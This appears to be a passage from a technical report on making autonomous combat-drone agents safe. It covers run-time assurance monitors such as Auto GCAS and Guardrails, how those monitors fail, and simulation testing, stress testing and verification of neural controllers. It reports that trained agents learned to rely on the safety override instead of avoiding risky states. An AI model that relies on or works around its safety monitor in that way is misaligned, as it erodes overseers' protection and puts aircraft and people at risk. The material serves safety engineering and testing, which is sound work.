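Going back along the route has a worst case of 8%, against 20% and 30% for the other responses, although it is not the safest response to either a missile site or a decoy. It makes sense when nobody can say which explanation is most likely. If intelligence officers were nearly sure that the radar was a decoy, continuing would be better. The numbers leave out the added risk to the pilot when the CCA retreats, so a commander may prefer to risk the uncrewed aircraft.

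The route already flown may not be safe, because a missile crew may have held its fire to trap the aircraft. Planners can at least prepare a fallback for each leg of the route and let the software update it as missile sites appear. The fallback must not rely on whatever caused the alarm. For example, if the aircraft's position is in doubt, an order to return to set coordinates could take it across the border. Designers must also decide what the aircraft does when an alarm and a lost link call for different actions, since jamming could easily cause both.

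### Requirements for open-world operation

A buyer could turn all this into requirements that a test team can mark as met or not met. The buyer would have to set the numbers for each mission.

- **Hidden novelties:** People independent of the supplier choose test cases from all eight kinds of novelty and keep them secret until the test. The agent meets set limits on aircraft lost, harm to others and mission failure for each kind.
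- **Realistic inputs:** In these tests the agent receives only what the aircraft's own sensors and data links would deliver, including false warnings, delays, dropouts and frozen readings at stated rates.
- **Unknown signals:** The software labels a signal that matches no library entry as unknown, tells the pilot and never assigns it the range of the nearest match.
- **Age and error:** Every threat and position on the agent's map carries a time and an error estimate. Safety margins around borders, missile zones and other aircraft grow as the error does.
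- **Fresh opponents:** An independent team trains new opponents against the final, frozen agent with an agreed amount of computing, and reports how often they win. It repeats the exercise after every significant update.
- **Detector performance:** The supplier states the false alarms per sortie, the share of novelties caught and the delay in seconds, separately for each kind of fault. The test team confirms these figures on flights that the supplier did not use to tune the detector.
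- **Value of responding:** For each automatic response, simulations show that acting on alarms gives better results than ignoring them, at both the peacetime and the wartime rate of novelties.
- **A usable fallback:** At every point on the planned route, the aircraft has a fallback that stays within the commander's limit on risk under each listed explanation and does not use the sensor in doubt.
- **No untested learning:** The agent's policy in the air is identical to the one that passed the tests. The software may change only listed facts, within set limits, and it records every change.

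## Limiting what the agent can do in flight

An agent that meets all these requirements can still give a command that would destroy the aircraft. Engineers therefore add run-time assurance, a separate, simpler system that overrides the agent before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. The best-proven example is in the F-16, where it protects human pilots from their own mistakes.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

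The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service in late 2014. It uses satellite navigation, a stored terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If it is, and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and then returns control.

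Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a 2016 flight in which software saved an F-16 and its student pilot. The student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. It was less than four seconds from the ground when the software rolled it upright and made it climb. The instructor, watching from another F-16, learned only from the cockpit recording that the software had flown the recovery.

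Lockheed Martin, the system's maker, counts 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s in *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force also claims three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Lockheed accepts only one of those three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one disputed case, a warning sounded 1,540 feet above the Gulf of Mexico and the pilot pulled up unaided. The F-22 version enforces a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, while the F-16 version follows the terrain, so an F-22 recovery is weaker evidence that the jet would have crashed.

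The dispute barely affects the overall record. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), says Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that first received it. Briggs (2026) reports in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* that the Navy has tested a similar system and found it ready for its older Hornets.

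Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a needless pull-up during close formation flying could itself cause a crash, and pilots won't keep using a system that spoils their low-level attacks. One pilot in a study that Hobbs and Li cite thought a single mistake would probably be enough for pilots to switch it off. So Auto GCAS waits until after the point where a competent pilot would have acted.

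### The parts of a run-time assurance system

Auto GCAS has the four parts that any run-time assurance system needs: a primary controller, a monitor, a backup manoeuvre and a switching rule. The primary controller can be a human pilot or a neural network, and engineers do not have to verify it. The monitor reads the aircraft's state and predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a limit. The backup manoeuvre is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and the switching rule determines when it replaces the primary controller's commands.

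This arrangement is attractive because nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave. If the other three parts work, the aircraft stays within its limits even when the network's commands are badly wrong. Hobbs and Li think run-time assurance is the most likely way to certify such controllers in the near term.

The monitor must not share the agent's faults. If both read the same frozen sensor, the agent may fly into danger without the monitor detecting it. Errors in shared stored data may have the same effect. In the YFQ-42A crash, for example, a monitor using the autopilot's wrong weight and balance figures might have relied on a recovery that the aircraft could not fly.

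### When the recovery has to start

Suppose an agent is diving a jet at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second towards an altitude floor, and the backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-up. The jet follows a curve with a radius of *V*²/(*g*(*n* − 1)), where *V* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *n* is the pull in g. The formula subtracts 1 because 1 g of the pull supports the aircraft's weight. The radius is therefore 62,500/(9.81 × 4), or about 1,590 metres.

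Levelling out from a 45-degree dive, the jet loses height equal to the radius of the pull-out times (1 − cos 45°), which is about 470 metres. It loses about another 180 metres for each second it takes to detect the problem, roll its wings level and build up to 5 g. With a one-second delay, the system must act about 650 metres above the floor.

The formula errs slightly on the safe side because gravity opposes the pull less while the nose is still down. A fuller calculation at constant speed gives a loss of 450 metres instead of 470. Errors in the other inputs can be much larger.

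| Case | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Height needed above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 180 m | 470 m | 650 m |
| Delay of two seconds | 350 m | 470 m | 820 m |
| Only 3 g available | 180 m | 930 m | 1,110 m |
| Speed of 350 m/s | 250 m | 910 m | 1,160 m |

A jet carrying a heavy load may be unable to pull 5 g. If the monitor calculates the recovery at 5 g and the jet can pull only 3 g, the recovery starts 460 metres too late. The monitor could always use the worst case, but it would then interrupt many safe dives.

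### From a limit to a safe set

Auto GCAS deals with one limit, the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a system that can enforce several limits at once.

The method starts with a safety function, *h*, which assigns a number to every possible state of the aircraft. A state consists of eight quantities: roll, pitch, heading, two position coordinates, height, roll rate and load in g. The function is positive when the aircraft is within the limit and negative when it is outside. For an altitude floor, *h* is the aircraft's height minus the floor's height. For several limits, *h* is the smallest of the values calculated for each limit, so breaking any one of them makes it negative.

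An aircraft with a positive *h* can still be unsafe. A jet 100 metres above the floor in the example dive has an *h* of 100, but no manoeuvre can keep it above the floor. Engineers therefore need the set of states from which the aircraft can still stay within the limits. Trying to calculate this set exactly, with 50 values for each of the eight quantities, would mean checking about 39 trillion states.

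Guardrails checks a single way out instead. As the aircraft flies, the software simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately and lasted for a set time. It takes the lowest value of *h* along that path. It also checks that the aircraft would end in a condition it can hold, such as level flight away from a border, and gives that ending a score, *h*<sub>b</sub>, that is negative if the aircraft falls short. The predicted margin is the lower of the two:

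*h*<sub>I</sub> = min(lowest *h* along the backup path, *h*<sub>b</sub> at its end)

The safe set contains every state where *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero or more. In the example, a jet 1,000 metres above the floor has a predicted margin of 350 metres, because the recovery would use 650 metres of height. At 650 metres above the floor the margin is zero, and the backup must begin at once. An aircraft that starts in the safe set and flies the backup never leaves the set, so while the margin is positive there is always at least one safe manoeuvre available.

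Guardrails belongs to a family of methods based on control barrier functions. These methods usually cap the speed at which the aircraft may approach a limit, and the cap falls to zero as the remaining distance does. If the cap is 10% of the remaining distance per second, a jet 500 metres from a border may approach it at up to 50 metres per second, and a jet 100 metres away at up to 10. The software then picks the command closest to the agent's that keeps the aircraft within the cap.

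Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* to keep a simulated aircraft clear of both other aircraft and borders. Their mathematics does not limit how hard the aircraft can roll or pull. Engineers can add such limits and relax the safety rule when no command satisfies both, but Molnar and colleagues note that this removes the formal guarantee. Guardrails avoids this problem by building its safe set from a manoeuvre that stays within the aircraft's control limits.

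### Blending the agent with the backup

Auto GCAS switches completely from the pilot to the backup. Guardrails mixes their commands, using a blending factor λ that runs from 0, when the agent flies, to 1, when the backup flies:

command = (1 − λ) × agent's command + λ × backup's command

The factor is λ = e<sup>−β*h*<sub>I</sub></sup>, where *h*<sub>I</sub> is the predicted margin and β is a constant that sets how quickly control shifts. If the margin falls below zero, λ stays at 1. The table shows the results for the example dive, using an invented β of 0.01 per metre. The agent commands 0.7 g, which would keep the dive straight, and the backup commands 5 g.

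| Height above the floor | Predicted margin | λ | Resulting pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 350 m | 0.03 | 0.8 g |
| 800 m | 150 m | 0.22 | 1.7 g |
| 700 m | 50 m | 0.61 | 3.3 g |
| 650 m | 0 m | 1 | 5 g |

In practice the early pull would make the dive shallower, so the aircraft might never reach the last row.

Abrupt switching interrupts the task, as in Have Remy, where exceeding a safety limit ended the run. It can also happen repeatedly, because an agent that gets control back after a recovery may dive again at once. With blending, the jet can fly along a limit for minutes while the agent keeps some control, which is useful for a CCA whose patrol line lies close to a border. Blending also spares the pilot a jolt, but that doesn't apply to an aircraft without a crew.

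Blending makes the backup interfere earlier. With β at 0.002 per metre instead of 0.01, the backup would have half the control at a margin of 350 metres. A very large β avoids this but behaves almost like a switch. Blending two sensible commands can also produce a bad one. If the agent steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an even blend flies straight at it. The backup still gets full control before the margin runs out, so the guarantee holds, but the aircraft has wasted some of that margin.

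### The September 2024 flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering fourteen test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter.

In the altitude test, the floor was at 18,700 feet and the ceiling at 22,700. The pilot pushed against the ceiling for a while and then against the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ soon fell back to a low value.

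In the border test, the pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. Later tests combined the border with the altitude floor and a limit on g. In one of them, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

The jet never crossed the floor, the ceiling or the border. The paper reports complete success, but the measured load overshot the g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the real control system's response was more complicated than the modeled one. A slightly tighter limit on the commands would probably fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the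 backup. Near the floor, Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary.

These flights are good evidence that the mathematics works on a real fighter, although there were only fourteen test points. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, because a human tries the obvious ways of breaking a limit, while a network issuing 50 commands a second could produce patterns that no pilot would. A harder test would be to train an agent in simulation solely to break the limits, as researchers trained agents to defeat Go programs, and then fly its best attempts.

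In April 2026, the Air Force's HAVE HOLIDAYS project put an outside supplier's agent on the X-62A and tested improved safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that the operator sets (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*).

### What the proof assumes

Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft under Guardrails never leaves its safe set if several conditions hold. The aircraft must start inside the set, and its backup manoeuvre must end in a state it can hold indefinitely. The safety function and the backup commands must vary without sudden jumps. The aircraft must also move as the model predicts, which requires the software to use the aircraft's true state.

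The model is much simpler than an F-16. It treats the jet as a point that always moves exactly where its nose is pointing. It also leaves out wind and changes in airspeed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. A wing can't produce as much lift at lower speeds, so a monitor that doesn't account for the lost speed could rely on a turn or pull-up that the jet can no longer make. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow.

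"Indefinitely" is also hard to achieve in a real aircraft. A 180-degree turn takes the jet away from the border, which is enough if there is only one border. In a closed area, the jet soon reaches the opposite side and must turn again, and eventually it runs out of fuel. A complete backup plan would have to include a way to return to base.

The weakest assumption in wartime is that sensing will be reliable. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS. If GPS is jammed, the estimated position could drift by 3 kilometres after two hours, and the monitor would then compare the jet's path with the wrong hills. A radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground below, can reveal the mismatch but can't detect a ridge ahead. The monitor then needs larger margins, which leave the agent less freedom to fly low in a valley.

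Avoiding friendly aircraft is harder still, because they move. AFRL has also flight-tested a version of Auto GCAS that prevents mid-air collisions. The laboratory considers it ready, but the system lacks an encrypted data link fast enough to share the jets' positions. Two jets flying head-on at 250 metres per second each close by 500 metres every second, so a position one second old is almost useless at close range. CCAs will fly in formation with each other and with crewed fighters while an enemy jams their links, so they need this protection more than most aircraft.

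### Agents that depend on the override

An agent may learn to rely on Auto GCAS recoveries, which pilots treat as near-disasters. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reliance in neural networks trained to steer simulated satellites. Run-time assurance during training helped guide the agents towards safe behaviour. But unless the reward included a penalty for each intervention, the agents came to depend on the system to take over in risky states instead of avoiding those states.

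That dependence can undo the override's protection. Suppose the override fails once in 10,000 interventions, and each failure destroys the aircraft. An agent that triggers it once in 1,000 sorties would lose one aircraft in 10 million sorties, while an agent that triggers it 50 times per sortie would lose one in 200. Designers should therefore penalise interventions in training, and test teams should count them in flight even when every one succeeds.

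The satellite programme enforced 14 limits at the same time, covering motion, power, temperature and the position of other objects. It used control barrier functions for most of them and a simple switch for limits that don't fit that form, such as fuel use. A human operator could set the limits through the control interface. Adjustable limits would suit a CCA, since borders and friendly routes change from one mission to the next, but they make data-entry errors dangerous. If someone enters a minimum altitude of 1,000 metres and the software reads it as feet, the monitor will enforce a minimum of 305 metres.

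### Why a missile site is harder than the ground

Every guarantee so far covers only limits that someone wrote down, and holds only if the model and the sensing are right. This method works well for avoiding the ground, which stays where the map shows it, but less well for other dangers.

| Limit | What the monitor must know | How well it can know this in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Structural load | Weight and acceleration | Well, from the aircraft's own data |
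| Ground | Position, height and terrain | Well, until jamming degrades navigation |
| Border | Position | Well at first, then worse as navigation drifts |
| Friendly aircraft | Their positions and next moves | Only as well as sensors and data links allow |
| Missile site | The launcher's position, type, reach and readiness | Often poorly, and sometimes not at all |

A designer could define a safety function for a missile site as the aircraft's distance from the launcher minus the missile's reach. But the reach varies with the aircraft's height, speed and direction. For example, a missile chasing a departing jet runs out of energy sooner. Intelligence estimates of the reach may also be wrong. If the launcher is missing from the map, the function doesn't include it, and the monitor shows a comfortable margin until the missile is launched.

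When the unlisted radar in the invented sortie switches on, the margin can instantly drop from positive to negative without any flying error. The proof doesn't cover this because it assumes that the aircraft starts in the safe set and can leave it only by flying out.

The method also requires a backup that keeps the aircraft safe, and within a missile's reach there may not be one. The predicted margin would then be negative whatever the aircraft did, and Guardrails would set λ to 1 and fly the backup until the margin recovered. The backup from the 2024 tests, a level 180-degree turn, would be a poor choice here. At 250 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 3.7 kilometres and lasts 46 seconds. A missile's guidance can easily predict the path of a jet that follows a steady curve at constant height for that long.

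It makes more sense to keep missile survival out of the hard limits. The monitor can stop the aircraft from hitting the ground, overstressing its airframe or colliding with friendly jets, while the agent evades missiles within those limits. Successful evasion is then not guaranteed, and only testing can show how good the agent is at it.

### Margins for uncertain threats

Planners can still use safety margins to keep an aircraft away from known sites. They can replace a fixed boundary with a probabilistic one, so that the aircraft stays outside it with a chosen level of confidence. Singletary and colleagues note that earlier barrier-function work on fixed-wing aircraft, including a version with probabilistic certificates, was limited to theory and simulation.

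In an invented example, two missile sites are 110 kilometres apart and each has an estimated reach of 40 kilometres, which leaves a gap 30 kilometres wide. If the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, a planner who wants 99% confidence must add 2.33 standard deviations, or about 12 kilometres, to each site's reach. Each site then blocks a radius of 52 kilometres, and the gap shrinks to about 6. If the launchers' positions are equally uncertain, the combined standard deviation is about 7 kilometres, each radius grows to 56 and the gap closes. The planner must then accept more risk, find another route or get better intelligence.

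If the estimate of the missile's reach is wrong, it's wrong for every aircraft on every sortie until someone corrects it, so the 99% doesn't mean that one flight in 100 strays into range at random. The bell curve is another assumption, and a poor one if the enemy has concealed a longer-range missile.

### When two limits conflict

Suppose the jet in the example dive also has a 4 g limit. At 4 g the pull-up takes 620 metres instead of 470, so with the delay the recovery must begin 800 metres above the floor. A monitor that includes both limits from the start will act at that height and keep the jet within both. But suppose a faulty height reading corrects itself when the jet is 700 metres above the floor. A 4 g pull-up would then take the jet 100 metres below the floor, while a 5 g pull-up would keep it above the floor but break the load limit.

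The safety function is the smallest of the separate values, so when it turns negative, it doesn't indicate which limit to give up. Designers also have to put metres, seconds and g on a common scale before comparing them, and an arbitrary choice of scale can determine which limit takes effect first.

Designers can rank the limits in advance, as the designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements. The right order depends on why each limit exists. If the 4 g limit exists to protect a pilot, as it did in the Guardrails flights, an uncrewed jet should exceed it when the limits conflict. If the wings might fail above 4 g and there are 1,500 metres of clear air below the altitude floor, the jet should descend below the floor instead.

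The same problem is more acute when the agent has to evade a missile. It may need to dive behind a hill to block a radar's line of sight while the monitor enforces a floor 1,000 metres above the ground. One solution is to set two floors. The upper floor applies in normal flight and is lifted when there is good evidence of a launch. The lower one, perhaps 150 metres above the ground, always applies. This gives the agent room to escape, but a false launch signal could lead it to descend within range of guns, so a single alarm from a novelty detector or warning receiver should not be enough to lift the upper floor.

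Commanders have to set some of the rankings, such as whether a CCA may cross the neutral border to save itself. But any ranking weakens the guarantee, because the proof covers only the limits that the aircraft can satisfy together. The system tries to meet the lower-ranked limits but can't guarantee that it will.

### More than one way out

Guardrails rated a state as safe only if one particular turn would work from it. With several backup manoeuvres, the state is safe if any of them works, so the predicted margin is the best of their individual margins. Suppose a CCA has a border close on its left and another CCA close on its right. Turning either way would break a limit, but a climb may satisfy both. A monitor with only the two turns available would have taken control much earlier.

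Each extra manoeuvre needs its own verification and in-flight simulation. The software also needs a rule to stop it switching back and forth between manoeuvres, since an aircraft that alternates between left and right turns completes neither. It could keep to the first manoeuvre it selects unless another becomes better by a set amount.

Designers could include evasive manoeuvres among the backups, but engineers could not verify them as thoroughly as a pull-up. They can verify a pull-up against the ground because they know where the ground is and how the jet flies, but they can assess a turn away from a missile only against missiles they have modelled.

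## Gathering evidence before flight

Testers have to assess most missile evasion in simulation, because they can't fire live missiles at a $30 million jet hundreds of times. They test an agent in a series of simulations, each more like the real aircraft but slower and more expensive to run than the one before.

### From software to the simulator cockpit

In software-in-the-loop simulation, the agent, the aircraft, its sensors and the missiles are all programs on ordinary computers. Testers can run thousands of copies at once, much faster than real time, so they should find most of the agent's bad tactics and limit violations at this stage.

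In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, testers run the agent on the computer that will fly in the jet and feed it simulated sensor data. This exposes timing faults. An agent that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If it normally needed 8 milliseconds but took 25 once in every 10,000 commands, it would be late 18 times an hour. A software simulation that waits for each command would never show this. The type of processor matters too. Lockheed's team found that tiny numerical differences between processors turned some of its agent's wins into losses.

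Human-in-the-loop simulators add a pilot in a mock cockpit, who directs simulated CCAs while flying a simulated fighter. They show whether pilots understand the aircraft's reports and can stop a bad turn in time. But they have to run in real time, so a day might produce 20 missions, compared with millions using software alone. The simulated enemy is another weakness. Gorton and colleagues note that computer-controlled forces in training simulators behave predictably, so instructors have to steer much of what they do by hand. Manual control may help when testing an agent, since it has never trained against an improvising instructor.

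Teams preparing for the X-62A flights moved from software simulation to hardware simulation in this way. According to Search, the preparation involved dozens of organisations and took months of planning. A joint Air Force and MIT team flew a new type of neural network within six months, which was fast for a programme where training could take years. Search also reports that, to keep to the schedule, teams often gave up trying other algorithms.

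Testers should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before they see any results. Otherwise a promising agent and a tight schedule will tempt them to relax the conditions. These are examples of what they could require:

| Stage | What is real | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The agent's code | No broken safety limits in an agreed number of scenarios that the supplier has not seen |
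| Hardware in the loop | The code and the flight computer | The same commands as in software, within a set tolerance, and none late |
| Human in the loop | The code, the computer and the pilot | Pilots notice and cancel deliberately wrong manoeuvres in time |

If engineers retrain the agent to fix a fault that appears on the flight computer, they must test the new version in software simulation again, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation.

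### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator is built on assumptions about the world, and engineers have to test them. The best public example comes from ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the developers of ACAS X convinced aviation authorities that it was safe.

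To test it against realistic traffic, the developers built a statistical model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the other generates how their movements change from moment to moment. The model also preserves links between quantities, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The team then flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft in two test campaigns and used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools.

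Engineers can check a fighter's flight model in much the same way. They record the stick and throttle movements during a real manoeuvre, replay them in the simulator and compare the two flight paths. The recorded manoeuvres have to include the kind that agents fly. A simulator that matches thousands of ordinary human turns may still mispredict the path of a jet that banks right and pushes to go left, as one of the Have Remy agents did.

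Models of enemy missiles are much harder to check. There is no archive of radar tracks from engagements with a new missile, and testers can't arrange scripted encounters with it. Analysts can work from observed launches, recorded radar signals, captured equipment and the physics of rocket motors. They can use physics to estimate the limits of a missile's speed and turning, but not to work out its guidance software, which the owner may change, or its crew's habits. Firing a friendly missile at a target drone helps validate only the model of that missile.

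Small errors in a simulation can determine whether an evasion appears to work. Suppose the simulated missile averages 1,000 metres per second, and an agent flying across its path detects it 10 kilometres away. The agent has 10 seconds, so an evasion that takes 9 seconds may succeed in every simulated run. But if the real missile averages 1,200 metres per second, the agent has only 8.3 seconds, and the same evasion comes too late. More runs with the slower missile would not reveal the problem.

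Testers can deal with some of this uncertainty by running the agent against several rival missile models, each consistent with the intelligence. They can report the results for each model separately, since an average could obscure the fact that one model usually defeats the agent.

### What a clean record can prove

Even with a perfect simulator, testers must decide how many runs are enough. An agent that fails in a fraction *p* of trials has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing every trial without a failure. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

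| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

The shortcut slightly overstates the bound when there are few trials, giving 21% instead of 19% for 14 trials. The Guardrails flights covered 14 test points, so counting successes alone would not rule out a failure rate of almost one in five. One failure in 100 trials raises the bound from 3% to about 4.7%.

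At ten minutes each, 300,000 trials would take 50,000 flight hours. A computing cluster running 1,000 copies of a simulator at 100 times real speed could finish them in half an hour. This speed makes simulation very attractive, but it also makes it easy for people to read too much into the results.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Suppose an agent completes 300,000 simulated sorties without a failure, but none of them includes a radar missing from the threat library. If such a radar appears in 1% of real sorties and the agent fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least one in 200, which is 500 times the bound.

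The trials must also be independent. If every run uses the same missile model, an error in that model affects them all, so for this purpose 300,000 runs may provide little more evidence than one.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad agent will pass by chance. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If a supplier submits 20 versions that are all this bad, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. Testers should therefore record every attempt and give the final version a fresh set of trials.

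### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Random trials are inefficient when failures are rare. Katz and colleagues point out that testers would need billions of runs to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. Importance sampling can provide the same information with far fewer runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correcting the result for this.

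In an invented example, an agent can fail only when an enemy launches a missile at close range, which happens in one sortie in 1,000. Testers put a close launch in half of their 10,000 simulated sorties and record 50 failures. The agent therefore fails in 1% of close launches, so its overall failure rate is 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000 sorties. With ordinary random sampling, 10,000 sorties would probably have produced no failures. But the estimate depends on how often close launches occur. If they happen in one sortie in 20, the overall failure rate rises to one in 2,000.

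Adaptive stress testing goes further by training a second agent to cause failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X. The agent controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction to climb or descend. It earned a reward for causing a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If it failed to cause one, it lost more points the farther apart the aircraft had passed, which guided its search toward near-collisions.

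The searching agent's score also included the logarithm of the probability of each movement it chose, so unlikely movements lowered the score more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the failures the search could find, the highest-scoring one was also the most likely.

The researchers searched for near-collisions from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found them in 18. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found near-collisions. Some of these exposed a coordination flaw. All three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and got the same instruction, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

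The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to near-collisions, and the searching agent then chose unlucky events. Some of the failures involved pilots who first flew hard in the opposite direction to their instructions, which real pilots rarely do. The other 82 searches don't prove that their starting positions were safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

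In a variant that compares two systems, the researchers looked for cases in which ACAS X allowed a near-collision but the older system, TCAS, did not. They searched from 2,700 starting positions, kept the ten best results from each and found 28 such cases among the 27,000. The reverse search, for near-collisions that TCAS allowed but ACAS X did not, found 39. Testers could use the same method to compare each CCA software update with the version it replaces. This would be a good way to find failures introduced by the update, which are easy to miss when the average score improves.

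For missile evasion, the searching agent could control gusts, late warnings, decoys and the timing of launches. But the preference for likely failures makes less sense in a war, because a missile crew, unlike an airline pilot, is trying to cause a collision and will look for whatever works, however unusual. Testers should probably run the search twice, once taking probabilities into account to find likely accidents, and once ignoring them to find weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

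### Proving what a neural network will do

No search can show that it has found every failure. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a statement holds for every possible input within a stated range. Some of the first examples came from collision avoidance, where engineers had compressed the large decision tables of ACAS X into small neural networks and researchers then tried to prove facts about them. One such claim, from Katz and colleagues, is that if both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below, the network will always advise against descending towards it.

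A very small network shows how such a proof works. It has two neurons and one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. The second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and engineers want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so a quick calculation gives a maximum total of 2, which is too high for a proof. The verifier then splits the range at zero. In each half, one neuron always outputs zero, so the total can't exceed 1, which proves the claim. Most leading tools likewise calculate quick bounds first and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

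The number of cases can double with each neuron. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, so a verifier could face up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, good bounds rule out nearly all of them at once.

An annual competition tracks progress in verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks 13 tools. A collision-avoidance network in the 2026 problems has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million.

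The ten-thousandfold increase in network size is a misleading measure of progress. Each question about the image classifier is whether small changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel, can alter the answer. For missile evasion, engineers would want a claim that covers every direction of attack and a wide range of speeds, which can be much harder to prove even for a small network.

Some of the problems come from aviation. Collins Aerospace, which also supplies mission software for CCAs, contributed networks with up to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One kind of problem is to check whether the estimate stays stable when up to 16 sensor readings change by as much as 40%.

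Rounding also complicates verification, because many methods assume exact arithmetic while real computers round their results. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples, which are inputs that break a claim. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it breaks the claim exactly, with the network running on a reference computer. An aircraft buyer should ask for a similar check on the actual flight computer.

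### Proving what the aircraft will do

These proofs cover only the network. To show that a jet stays above an altitude floor, engineers must combine the network with equations for the jet's motion and follow both through time. The network's command changes the aircraft's position and speed, which become the network's next inputs. Each step loosens the bounds, so after enough steps the calculated range of positions may include the ground even if the real aircraft would never get near it.

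In 2018, Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues published a simplified F-16 model with automated manoeuvres, including ground collision avoidance, as a public benchmark that gave researchers a shared problem to work on. Its flight model has 13 equations, according to Search, who also used it in the Tunnel simulator. Simulating one recovery with such a model is easy, but proving that the jet recovers from every starting condition in a range is far harder, even when an ordinary controller flies it instead of a neural network.

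*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports some of the best recent results on neural networks that control moving systems. Its tool, CLIPPER, analyses the network and the motion together, and can split the range of possible aircraft states partway through a flight as well as at the start. CLIPPER solved ten of 12 standard problems, and the best rival tool solved eight. The claim to be proved was true in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved six of those. In the other four the claim was false, and CLIPPER calculated where the system could go.

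CLIPPER was also often much faster. On a problem about steering a simple vehicle, it took 79 seconds, while two older tools took 66 minutes and four and a half hours. But no tool in the comparison could solve a quadrotor drone problem with 12 state variables and 50 time steps. An agent that issues 50 commands a second takes 50 steps in one second, and evading a missile may take 30 seconds.

Some requirements can't be checked with leading verification tools. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) started from the requirement that a small gliding drone settle close to its intended path and stay there forever. One leading tool could not handle unlimited time, and another could not handle the equations of continuous motion.

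A proof also applies only to the model it uses. Molnar and colleagues proved their collision-avoidance method safe for an aircraft described by seven variables. They then simulated it on a much more detailed model but did not prove it safe there. A proof of successful missile evasion would also need a model of the missile, and every error in that model would carry over into the proof. Verification is therefore most useful for narrow claims, such as that an agent never commands more than a set load or never releases a weapon without permission.
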